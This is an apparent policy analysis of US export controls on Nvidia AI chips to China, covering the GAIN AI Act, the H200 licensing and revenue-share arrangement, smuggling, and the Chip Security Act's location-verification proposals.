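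Nvidia must also check its other American orders. Suppose a university ordered 500 H200s months ago and Nvidia has missed the normal delivery date. The backlog test includes comparable chips that use a similar production process or similar supplies, and the H20 and H200 belong to the same generation. The university's overdue order therefore holds up all 8,000 of the Chinese company's H20s until Nvidia fills it. Nvidia must then also certify that it cannot reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog over the following 12 months. Six weeks may pass before BIS starts to consider the application.

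Because customers were waiting months for chips, few large orders would pass these tests. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) described the queue as effectively barring sales by Nvidia and AMD.

However, the definition of a backlog gave the companies a loophole. An order counted only if the seller could not deliver it within "commercially standard" lead times. In late 2024, customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, according to MacKenzie. If a year counted as standard, an order that had been waiting eleven months would not be part of a backlog. BIS, which answered to an administration that opposed the act, would have written the guidance on which lead times were standard.

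### Why the sponsors chose a queue

The sponsors presented the act as help for American customers. Warren said in Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) that small businesses and start-ups should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". Bloomberg Government reported that the "America first" framing was meant to appeal to the Trump administration.

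The queue had other political advantages over a ban. Trump had just cleared the H20, so a ban would have openly overruled him, while the queue let a Republican restrict the same sales under the president's own slogan. It also avoided the technical dispute about how dangerous the H20 was, because Nvidia would have to show that no American was waiting for chips, rather than argue that the H20 was too weak to matter. Supporters who wrote to Senate leaders in September called the text "a measured, technical, and time-sensitive solution", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025).

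The GAIN AI Act would have given China hawks a tough restriction that a president could not bargain away. It would have given safety groups such as ARI a longer American lead, by leaving less computing power for China and more for American developers. It offered nothing to people who want AI development to slow down everywhere, because it would have shifted chips from China to the United States without reducing their number.

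The large cloud companies had commercial reasons to join them. In mid-November, BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* reported that Microsoft publicly supported the act, Amazon's cloud division supported it privately, and Anthropic was also in favour. Meta and Google had taken no position, according to Business Recorder's article of the same title (2025).

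Besides priority over Chinese buyers, the November bill offered these companies an exemption from export licences if they qualified as "trusted" American companies. They favoured this clause, according to investingLive (2025). Under the 2023 rules, an American cloud company building a data centre in Saudi Arabia needed a licence for its chips. A trusted company would not need one as long as it kept control of the chips. To qualify, a company would need strong security, yearly audits, at least half of its computing power in the United States, and no more than 10 per cent ownership by entities from countries of concern.

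The exemption was a real concession by the hawks. Its conditions did not mention renting the chips to Chinese customers, so a trusted company could have expanded abroad with less government scrutiny while the remote-access gap stayed open.

Putting American buyers first is also a weak way to keep chips from an adversary, because it holds back sales only while chips are scarce. If supply caught up with American demand, Nvidia could truthfully sign the certificate for a million H200s, and BIS and the president would again decide whether to allow the sale. Banks and Cotton could accept this if they expected the shortage to last, but the act did much more to protect American buyers than to limit China's computing power.

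### Whether Americans were waiting for chips

Nvidia mainly argued in reply that the act addressed a problem that did not exist. "Our sales to customers worldwide do not deprive U.S. customers of anything," a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware. The company also called it "categorically false" that selling the H20 had reduced its supply of other chips.

Nvidia's claim is plausible for the H20s it already had in stock, which few American customers would have wanted. It is less convincing for the H20s that Nvidia reportedly ordered from TSMC that summer, because each one uses as much silicon as an H100, along with scarce high-speed memory. Nvidia could still be right if TSMC had spare capacity on its older production lines, but Nvidia's statement gave no figures.

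Huang had meanwhile told investors that "everything's sold out", which MacKenzie cited in support of the act. The remark doesn't prove that Americans were made to wait so that Chinese buyers could be supplied. But a sold-out company can fill an extra order from China only by using spare capacity or chips that would otherwise go to another customer.

The critics had better evidence from the cloud companies. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quoted Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who said on 29 October that the company had been short of space and power rather than chips. A day later Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said that power was perhaps the bottleneck and that chips might later become the bottleneck instead. Two weeks after Hood's remark, newspapers reported that Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, which was meant to relieve a chip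 shortage.

Microsoft may have wanted to guard against a later shortage, or cared more about the exemption for its foreign data centres. Either way, Hood's remark weakens the sponsors' argument about the largest buyers. It has little bearing on start-ups and universities, which the September draft singled out and which have far less bargaining power with Nvidia.

In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell cited a July statement by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that America had more than enough chips for the next couple of years. That forecast did not hold up well, as Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that Nvidia was short of GPUs.

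Nvidia's claim that no American customers were waiting for chips also weakens its case against the act. If that was true, the company could have published a notice, waited a few weeks and signed the certificate. Nvidia would have lost much business under the act only if some Americans did want the chips. Its best answer is that signing the certificate was risky even for a seller with no backlog, and this was the more serious part of the critics' case.

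### Prices, forecasts and the Diffusion Rule

Brookings argued that a right of first refusal would push down the price of American chips. A foreign buyer has less reason to negotiate or offer much if an American buyer can claim the chips at the last minute. Foreign chipmakers could also read the public notices and use them to win customers from Nvidia.

The point about foreign rivals fits the September draft, which would have made public the price and quantity of every planned sale. The November Senate bill protected prices, contract terms and customers' names from disclosure, though Moolenaar's companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), did not. The point about prices depends on the market, because a seller with a waiting list can turn to the next customer and loses little if a Chinese buyer walks away. The hawks wanted the bill to make Chinese buyers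 walk away.

Brookings had a stronger argument about the 12-month forecast. Nvidia depends on TSMC and on memory suppliers, and a problem at one of their factories could create a backlog that nobody at Nvidia had expected. Officials might later decide that the company should have foreseen it, and the act called for penalties for misrepresentation. The November bill offered some protection by limiting the test to what a seller could "reasonably foresee" from information it had. But that information included what the seller told its investors, so a remark like "everything's sold out" could have become evidence against Nvidia. A cautious company might have given up legal sales rather than risk a penalty. Brookings argued against the bill even though two of its donors, Amazon and Microsoft, supported it.

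Howell mainly complained that the act was protectionism presented as national security. He wrote that it would ration weaker chips that Chinese users could otherwise buy freely. This was wrong about the H20, which had needed a licence since April. But he was right that the act favoured American companies that buy chips over those that sell them, and its supporters said so openly. They also had a security argument, since a chip that goes to an American developer cannot help a Chinese one.

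He also warned that extra paperwork would slow deliveries, and quoted David Sacks's claim that "excessive bureaucratic delays are a gift for Huawei". Each sale would have been delayed by three to six weeks, but Huawei had few chips to spare, so it could not have gained much.

Nvidia and Howell both said the act would revive Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. The comparison was partly fair in September, when the draft required licences for a large part of the world. But the Diffusion Rule would also have limited how much computing power most countries could have, and the draft set no such limits. The November bill was less like the rule, because it confined the act's licence requirement to China and similar countries and let trusted American companies build elsewhere without a licence. It still resembled the rule in one way. Howell described the Diffusion Rule as a way to keep at least half of the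 chipmakers' AI production for American users, and the bill would have required trusted companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, though only if they wanted the exemption.

### Through the Senate without a separate vote

The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its version of the defence bill in July, by 26 votes to 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Banks and Warren submitted their amendment two months later. The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, then included the requirement in a broad amendment of his own on 4 September, as Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) reported. After that, the act's opponents had to persuade Wicker to remove the requirement or find enough senators to vote against it.

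Sacks tried to persuade Senate Republicans to drop the act. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration worried that the act would undermine its plan to flood world markets with American technology and conflict with its recent deals on chip sales to China. The second worry was well founded, since the act could have stopped the H20 sales that Trump had just agreed to.

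The pressure failed in the Senate, which passed the defence bill by 77 votes to 20. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called this a setback for the industry. But the senators were voting on the whole defence bill, and Washington Technology described the package that contained the act as one of "noncontroversial amendments". The vote shows that few senators were willing to hold up the defence bill over chips, but not that all 77 who voted for it would have defended the act against the White House.

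Moolenaar had offered the September text of the act as an amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives, but the House passed its defence bill on 10 September without it. The act's supporters therefore needed the House negotiators to accept a provision that the House had not adopted.

### The defeat in December

The leaders of the two Armed Services Committees hoped to finish a joint text by Thanksgiving, in late November. By then the White House was lobbying both chambers against the act. Sacks and other officials told Banks that it would have little effect because the Commerce Department already regulated chip exports, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. Trump had still not taken a position in mid-November, but on 20 November Bloomberg Government reported that White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject the measure.

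The officials were right that Commerce could already refuse any sale to China, but the act would have changed which sales it could approve. The administration wanted to keep control of those approvals, and it probably would not have spent weeks fighting a bill with little effect.

Huang came to Washington on 3 December to "answer questions about AI", as he told reporters outside the office of the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, according to Transport Topics. By 12.50 that afternoon, Washington time, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) had reported the act's removal. The defence bill was due out two days later. The negotiators had probably decided, or nearly decided, before Huang arrived, though he may have settled the matter that morning.

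Bloomberg attributed the decision to "lawmakers" without naming any. Wicker would have been one of the Senate's main negotiators, and he had put the act into the bill himself. That suggests resistance from the House, or from Republicans in either chamber who did not want to defy the White House, though Wicker may also have traded the act for something else.

Nvidia's lobbying clearly helped. Its executives and allies gave Republicans reasons to oppose an act promoted as "America first", and Huang could get meetings with the president and the Speaker. But Microsoft and Amazon are also rich and have long experience in Washington, and they lost. Nvidia's advantage was that the White House agreed with it. Republican leaders had more to fear from a quarrel with Trump over the defence bill than from disappointing two cloud companies, one of which had supported the act only in private.

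The timing of the removal helped Nvidia, because the White House was deciding whether to let it sell the much stronger H200 to China, and the GAIN AI Act would have required it to offer those chips to Americans first. China hawks in Congress were already working on another bill, the Secure and Feasible Exports Act (SAFE Act), which would have written the existing limits on sales to China into law without giving American buyers priority.

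## The H200: sales to China approved for a share of the revenue

On 8 December 2025, days after negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers in China" if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). The decision followed Trump's autumn summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. Nvidia still could not sell Blackwell chips to China, but the H200 was 6.7 times as powerful as the H20 by the measure in the export rules.

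Nvidia applied on 19 December, before the details were settled, to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The same day, Brian Mast introduced his bill to let Congress review such sales, which Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) presented as the House Republicans' response. Most Republicans avoided criticising the president in public, but several members and staff in both chambers privately "weren't happy about the sales", according to a source in Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

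### The January rule

BIS turned the announcement into a rule in mid-January 2026. It had been refusing nearly every application to send an H200 to China, but would now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualified easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's nearest equivalent, the MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above it. Even the half-strength Blackwell that Nvidia had planned for China was far over the limit, with a TPP of about 30,000.

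A seller also had to meet several conditions:

- **Volume.** It could send China at most half as much of a given chip as it sold to American customers.
- **American supply.** It had to show that the exports would not use up production capacity that American customers needed.
- **The buyer.** The Chinese purchaser had to have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening its own customers.
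- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States had to check the chip's performance and security.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes BIS on the last two. The condition on American supply resembles the GAIN AI Act, which the White House had just helped defeat. BIS wrote this condition and could relax it at any time, whereas the act would have bound both BIS and the president.

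The January rule's volume limit was looser than it sounds, because it rose with American purchases of H200s, regardless of what China could make. John Moolenaar had proposed a limit tied to Chinese chips, which would have stayed tight for as long as Huawei was short of capacity. The screening condition also relied heavily on the buyer's own procedures, and a laboratory test in America cannot show where a chip goes afterwards.

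At a House hearing that week, Mast warned that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". The witnesses doubted that China was about to take the lead in making AI chips, but they agreed that American chips could speed up its AI and military programmes.

### Collecting the 25 per cent

The government collected its share at the American border. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States and pay a 25 per cent import tariff before shipping them to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the detour as a way to collect the money. The testing requirement also provided an official reason for the detour.

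The tariff was safer legally than the 15 per cent arrangement for the H20, because a tariff is a tax on imports rather than a licence fee or an export tax. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president impose tariffs on grounds of national security. The reasoning is still odd, since the government cited national security to tax chips that were imported only for re-export to China.

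The better legal footing did not resolve the hawks' concern that the government had a financial reason to approve sales. The new rate was higher and applied to a more expensive chip.

### What the sales would add to China's computing power

The Commerce Department went on to approve 879,868 chips, some of them AMD's. If all had been H200s, the conversion into H20s by TPP would be:

879,868 × 15,832 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 5.9 million

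That is more than four times the 1.3 million H20s that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had on order when the government stopped those sales in April 2025. But by memory bandwidth, which is the better guide for inference, an H200 equals only 1.2 H20s, so the approved chips would equal about 1.1 million H20s.

Estimates of the effect on America's lead depend on how many chips China would make itself. IFP estimated, in figures David Feith presented to the Senate, that America would produce 43 to 111 times as much AI computing power as Huawei in 2026. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the approved chips equal about 232,000 of Nvidia's B300s, while Huawei's output equals at most 160,000. If all the approved chips had reached China in 2026, the ratio would have fallen to between 18 and 23, or to six or seven if Commerce had approved everything the companies asked for.

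This calculation leaves out smuggled and rented chips, which already gave China more computing power than Huawei's output suggests. It also relies on TPP, which overstates the B300's performance. Measured in 8-bit arithmetic, each H200 counts for 50% more than it does under TPP, so the sales would have narrowed the gap further.

Scott Alexander gives a much wider range for the effect of export policy, from a 30-fold American advantage down to 1.7-fold. By IFP's production figures, China would need nearly 15 million H200s to reduce the advantage to 1.7-fold, several times what anyone requested. An advantage that small is plausible only if the US also allowed Blackwell sales. The H200 sales could have eliminated most of America's lead in new chips while leaving China far from parity.

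### Who got the licences

Commerce kept the details of the licences confidential for most of 2026. The Export Control Reform Act requires it to hand over such records when the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee asks. Rep. Gregory Meeks's office announced that he and Elizabeth Warren had used this power to demand information on the planned sales. The act also allows a committee to publish what it receives if secrecy would harm the national interest, and Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did so on 19 November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes the release as the most detailed in the act's history.

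The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS approved about a quarter of them across 21 applications. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, a third of what Nvidia had requested for Tencent in that one December application. Alibaba could buy 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four were on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies.

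In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire, the former official who has estimated Chinese chip output, called it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list. The four companies' 272,000 chips make up 31 per cent of the approvals, but the records marked the licences as "approved, not shipped", so the figure does not describe chips sent to China. The Pentagon also added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences. McGuire's question about how seriously BIS reviewed the applications is still fair, because a company can supply the military before the Pentagon lists it.

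Every application rated the risk of diversion as low, even though several of them listed intermediaries that the committee suspected of being fronts for smugglers. The New York Times later found that two of these intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, had empty offices. It is not clear whether BIS approved sales through either. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

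Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought the records showed some restraint, since BIS had approved only about one chip in four. Nvidia likewise said the review had taken more than half a year and imposed "strict conditions and limited volumes". But a low approval rate is weak evidence of a careful review, because companies that expect their requests to be cut have good reason to ask for more than they need. And 3.4 million chips is not far below the four to five million that Huang gave as Nvidia's entire output for 2025.

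In March 2026 Senators Warren and Jim Banks, who had written the GAIN AI Act together, asked the administration to suspend the H200 licences, but by May BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips.

### Beijing's limits

None of those companies had received a chip by then. Beijing had hesitated from the start, and within days of Trump's announcement David Sacks complained that China was rejecting American chips. In late January Beijing reportedly gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy, but Feith testified that no H200s had arrived by April. In July Kessler told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but described them as "very few". That month, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also reported more licensed buyers but hardly any deliveries.

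Also in July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have a limited number of H200s, possibly under 200,000 in total, for training models. The officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. This division was sensible because the H200's lead over domestic chips is largest in training, while inference can run on weaker hardware and would give Huawei steady orders. By TPP, 200,000 H200s equal about 1.3 million H20s, almost exactly the number in the order that Washington had blocked in April 2025 as a danger to national security.

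By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports to the mainland, according to two people cited by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries.

Sacks was right that Beijing was turning H200s away, but Chinese companies would have bought far more of them if their government had allowed it. At the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price.

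### Approved, shipped and paid for

Politicians and journalists have described the size of the H200 trade by the number of chips Washington approved, the number that arrived, or the money Nvidia received, and these measures differ greatly.

| Quantity | Figure | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that companies asked to export | 3,444,160 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Chips that BIS approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
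| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| H200s that reached large internet companies | About 10,000 each for several companies | By early November 2026 |
| Nvidia's revenue from licensed Hopper chips in China | $2.4 billion | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |

"Shipped" is the most ambiguous of the three terms. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse counts as exported, even though under Chinese rules it has not yet been imported and no AI developer on the mainland can use it.

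Nobody has published how many chips the $2.4 billion represents, but prices allow a rough estimate. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* reported that a Chinese university paid 437,350 yuan, or a little over $60,000, for one H200 in October. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy just under 40,000 chips. Nvidia surely charged less than a reseller would in a severe shortage. But even at $24,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy only 100,000, about 11 per cent of the number approved.

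The revenue also casts some doubt on the reported size of the stockpile. Licensed H200s had brought in less than $1 billion in the previous quarter, so Nvidia had booked at most about $3.4 billion over the six months to October. That would be less than $6,000 for each of 600,000 chips, far too little for an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet booked the sale of most of the chips in Hong Kong, or Reuters' two sources overestimated the number.

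Nvidia's total revenue from China is also a poor measure of its H200 sales there, because most of it came from products outside the licensing deal. Customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5 per cent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October. Their share was about $11 billion, more than four times the revenue from licensed chips.

The government's share of the licensed sales would be about $600 million for the quarter if the value declared at the border matched the sale price. The 15 per cent deal on the H20 had brought in perhaps $9 million.

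### Why Nvidia stopped

Colette Kress announced the halt on 17 November 2026, during her first earnings call as interim chief executive. "We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China," she said. She did not say why Nvidia had stopped, when it had shipped the last chips, or whether it might start again. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

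Beijing's import limits are one likely cause, but they do not explain the timing very well. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, said after the committee's release that sales had been small because Beijing had not authorised imports. A company with a large stock waiting at the border has little reason to send more. But Beijing had been restricting imports all year, and Nvidia's licensed sales had still more than doubled from one quarter to the next, so a halt in November suggests that something else had changed.

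Nvidia's position in Washington had changed. Huang had resigned the week before, after reports of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and the scandal drew attention to cases of chip smuggling that the government had left unpunished. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule barring Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's chips in other countries. The next day, Nvidia announced the halt and a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board knew that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

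CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* noted that the company was stopping despite the earlier approval, which Washington had not withdrawn. Nvidia was giving up about 2 per cent of its revenue, and demand elsewhere was strong enough for it to forecast record revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter. Stopping let it tell Congress, which was about to question Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that the sales were over, a point it made in its statement on the licence records two days later. Political pressure in America probably decided when the company stopped, and Beijing's limits had already reduced the revenue it would lose by stopping.

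### Washington's part and Beijing's

Without Trump's decision in December 2025, no H200s could have been sold legally to China. BIS then rejected or left undecided roughly three quarters of what the companies had requested, and its conditions and reviews helped delay the first deliveries until the middle of 2026.

After that, Beijing had more influence on how many chips arrived. It reportedly rationed them to fewer than 200,000, less than a quarter of what Washington had approved, and even fewer were delivered. If Beijing had accepted every licensed chip, Chinese developers might have received around 780,000 more than they did. No American critic of the sales blocked nearly that many in 2026.

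The two governments' decisions were partly connected, however. Washington had already changed its mind once over the H20, and members of Congress were trying to reverse the H200 decision almost as soon as Trump made it. Chinese planners had good reason to doubt that any American supply would last, and to ration imports so that Huawei kept its customers. The hawks may therefore have contributed to Beijing's caution without passing a law. But given China's long record of promoting its own industries, it would probably have imposed some limit anyway.

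The outcome suited the hawks and their allies in the safety groups, but either government could change it. The January rule still allows the sales. The chips reported to be in Hong Kong have about as much total TPP as four million H20s, and they could reach mainland data centres quickly if Beijing approved the imports and Nvidia released any that it still owned.

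## The Chip Security Act: checking where exported chips are

Smugglers were supplying China with unlicensed chips while Washington and Beijing argued over licensed ones. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025, over twice the number of H200s that Beijing was reportedly willing to let in during 2026. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would make exporters check that their chips have not ended up in China. It drew less opposition in Congress than the other chip bills, partly because it does not address which chips America should sell.

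### The scale of the smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered set a minimum, and researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told Tavenner that the total depends heavily on whether 50 or 90 per cent of the trade is still hidden. At 50 per cent, the total is twice the known amount, and at 90 per cent it is ten times. This uncertainty is why the top of the range that David Feith gave the Senate was more than five times the bottom.

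The Center for AI Safety cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled in 2024. If that figure and the two-year total of 450,000 are both right, smuggling more than doubled in 2025, but the two estimates may come from different models.

Smugglers usually move chips to China through Southeast Asia. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of GPUs or 10,000. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025 after a brief stop in Southeast Asian ports.

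The way companies sell chips makes this easier. Chip designers often don't deal with the final user, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on the way. Most chips sold abroad never enter the United States, so American customs officers can't stop them.

To catch smugglers, BIS relies on licensing and trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and a limited number of inspections abroad. Transformer described the agency's resources as "extremely constrained". Tao Burga of IFP said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that there is currently "no reliable way" for BIS to know where chips end up after export. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has said that his agency catches significant smuggling but that he fears it is "just the tip of the iceberg".

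The government had already tried tracking some shipments itself. In August 2025, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* quoted a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert. These trackers can help build a case against a suspect, but they miss diverted shipments that the authorities had no reason to track.

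### The prosecutions

Several criminal cases became public shortly before the House committee voted on the bill in March 2026. The week before the vote, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The day before the vote, the Justice Department announced a case against two Americans and a Chinese national accused of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is about $283,000 per chip, so the "chips" were probably servers containing several chips each.

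The defendants in one of the cases had allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove labels and reattach them. If so, they expected an inspection. Such tactics can fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels, which matters because inspection is one of the methods the bill came to allow.

### What the bill first required

Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that Huizenga's House version had eight sponsors, four from each party. They included Bill Foster, a physicist who had designed chips, and the leaders of the House select committee on China, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi.

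The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before it left for a foreign country or changed hands in one. Commerce could demand only techniques that were feasible on the day the bill became law. Within the same 180 days, it also had to make licence holders report promptly to the head of BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip:

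- was somewhere other than the place named in the licence application;
- had gone to a different user; or
- had been the target of tampering, including attempts to fake its location.

In a second stage, Commerce would have had a year to study additional security features and two more years to require any it judged appropriate. The study would have had to cover ways to check what a chip is computing ("workload verification") and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips.

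The May 2025 bill did not rule out kill switches, which shut a chip down remotely, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. Its study of modified functionality pointed towards both. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected that the bill's second stage could lead to chips that slowed down or switched off on command, which was a reasonable reading of the text.

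### How the text changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revision dated 15 July, stated that nothing in the act directed Commerce to require features that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The revision also removed the studies of workload verification and modified functionality, doubled the first deadline to a year, and exempted companies like TSMC that make chips to other companies' designs.

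The same draft let exporters comply through periodic inspections at the customer's site, certificates from an American company that kept secure control of the chips, signals that showed roughly where a chip was, or other methods approved by Commerce. Chips held by a trusted cloud company might therefore never need to transmit their location electronically.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further revision in March 2026. On 28 June, Huizenga offered another, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who worries about extinction from AI and claims no legal expertise, compared the March version with the original and complained that the deadlines had become far too long. Rehman quoted the changed clauses, most of which remain in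 the June text.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Defence bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a check must establish | The chip's location | Whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | Same as March |
| How far Commerce must go | Feasible techniques | "To the maximum extent practicable" | As far as its own recommendations to Congress support |
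| First checks required | Within 180 days | Within a year | Within a year |
| Reports to BIS | Required if the exporter has credible information about a problem | Required if a check cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may require such reports |
| Study of stronger checks | Within a year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger checks themselves | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

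The stronger checks could therefore arrive as late as four years after the bill becomes law, compared with three under the original. The new test is also narrower. Destinations of concern are countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, and any others that Commerce adds. A chip that moves from Malaysia to Indonesia without permission would have failed a check under the first bill but might pass one under the later versions.

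The June amendment lets Commerce waive the requirements altogether if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness. Commerce must first determine that the requirements are inconsistent with national security and that its other powers cannot deal with competition from unregulated foreign chips. It must then give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. A president who wanted to help Nvidia would have to meet these conditions, but the waiver still makes the act easier to avoid than the GAIN AI Act, which had no waiver for its certificate requirement.

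### How a signal's delay locates a chip

The most promising technique is delay-based, or ping-based, location verification. A signal takes time to travel, so a chip that answers quickly must be near the computer that sent the question. Suppose an exporter has permission to send a server to a data centre in Singapore:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place in Singapore sends the chip a random number over the internet and starts a clock.
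2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the reply in advance.
3. The landmark server stops the clock, checks the signature and works out the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way:

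maximum distance = 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, or more than 17 even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light (about 300 kilometres per millisecond). A reply within 4 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen.

A chip looks farther away than it is because real cables do not run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign its answer. If a chip in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds to reply, the calculation shows only that it is within 1,000 kilometres, and the operator may have to test it again or use another landmark. An honest customer can therefore fail to prove where a chip is. But as Dorsey points out in the Heritage Foundation's case for the bill, attackers can add delay but cannot remove it, so a smuggler in Shenzhen cannot make a chip seem to be in Singapore just by interfering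 with the signal.

The method can only narrow a chip's location to an area. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an IAPS paper, concluded that it is much less precise than GPS but precise enough to enforce export controls. Whether it is precise enough depends on the country. A chip that replies to a landmark in Hanoi within 4 milliseconds could still be in the Chinese city of Nanning, about 330 kilometres away, so verification in Vietnam would need faster replies or more landmarks than in Singapore.

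GPS would be more exact, but its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Ping-based checks can also use a feature already in modern Nvidia GPUs, which can prove their identity cryptographically. Cloud companies use this feature for other security purposes, and engineers have demonstrated the location method on H100s.

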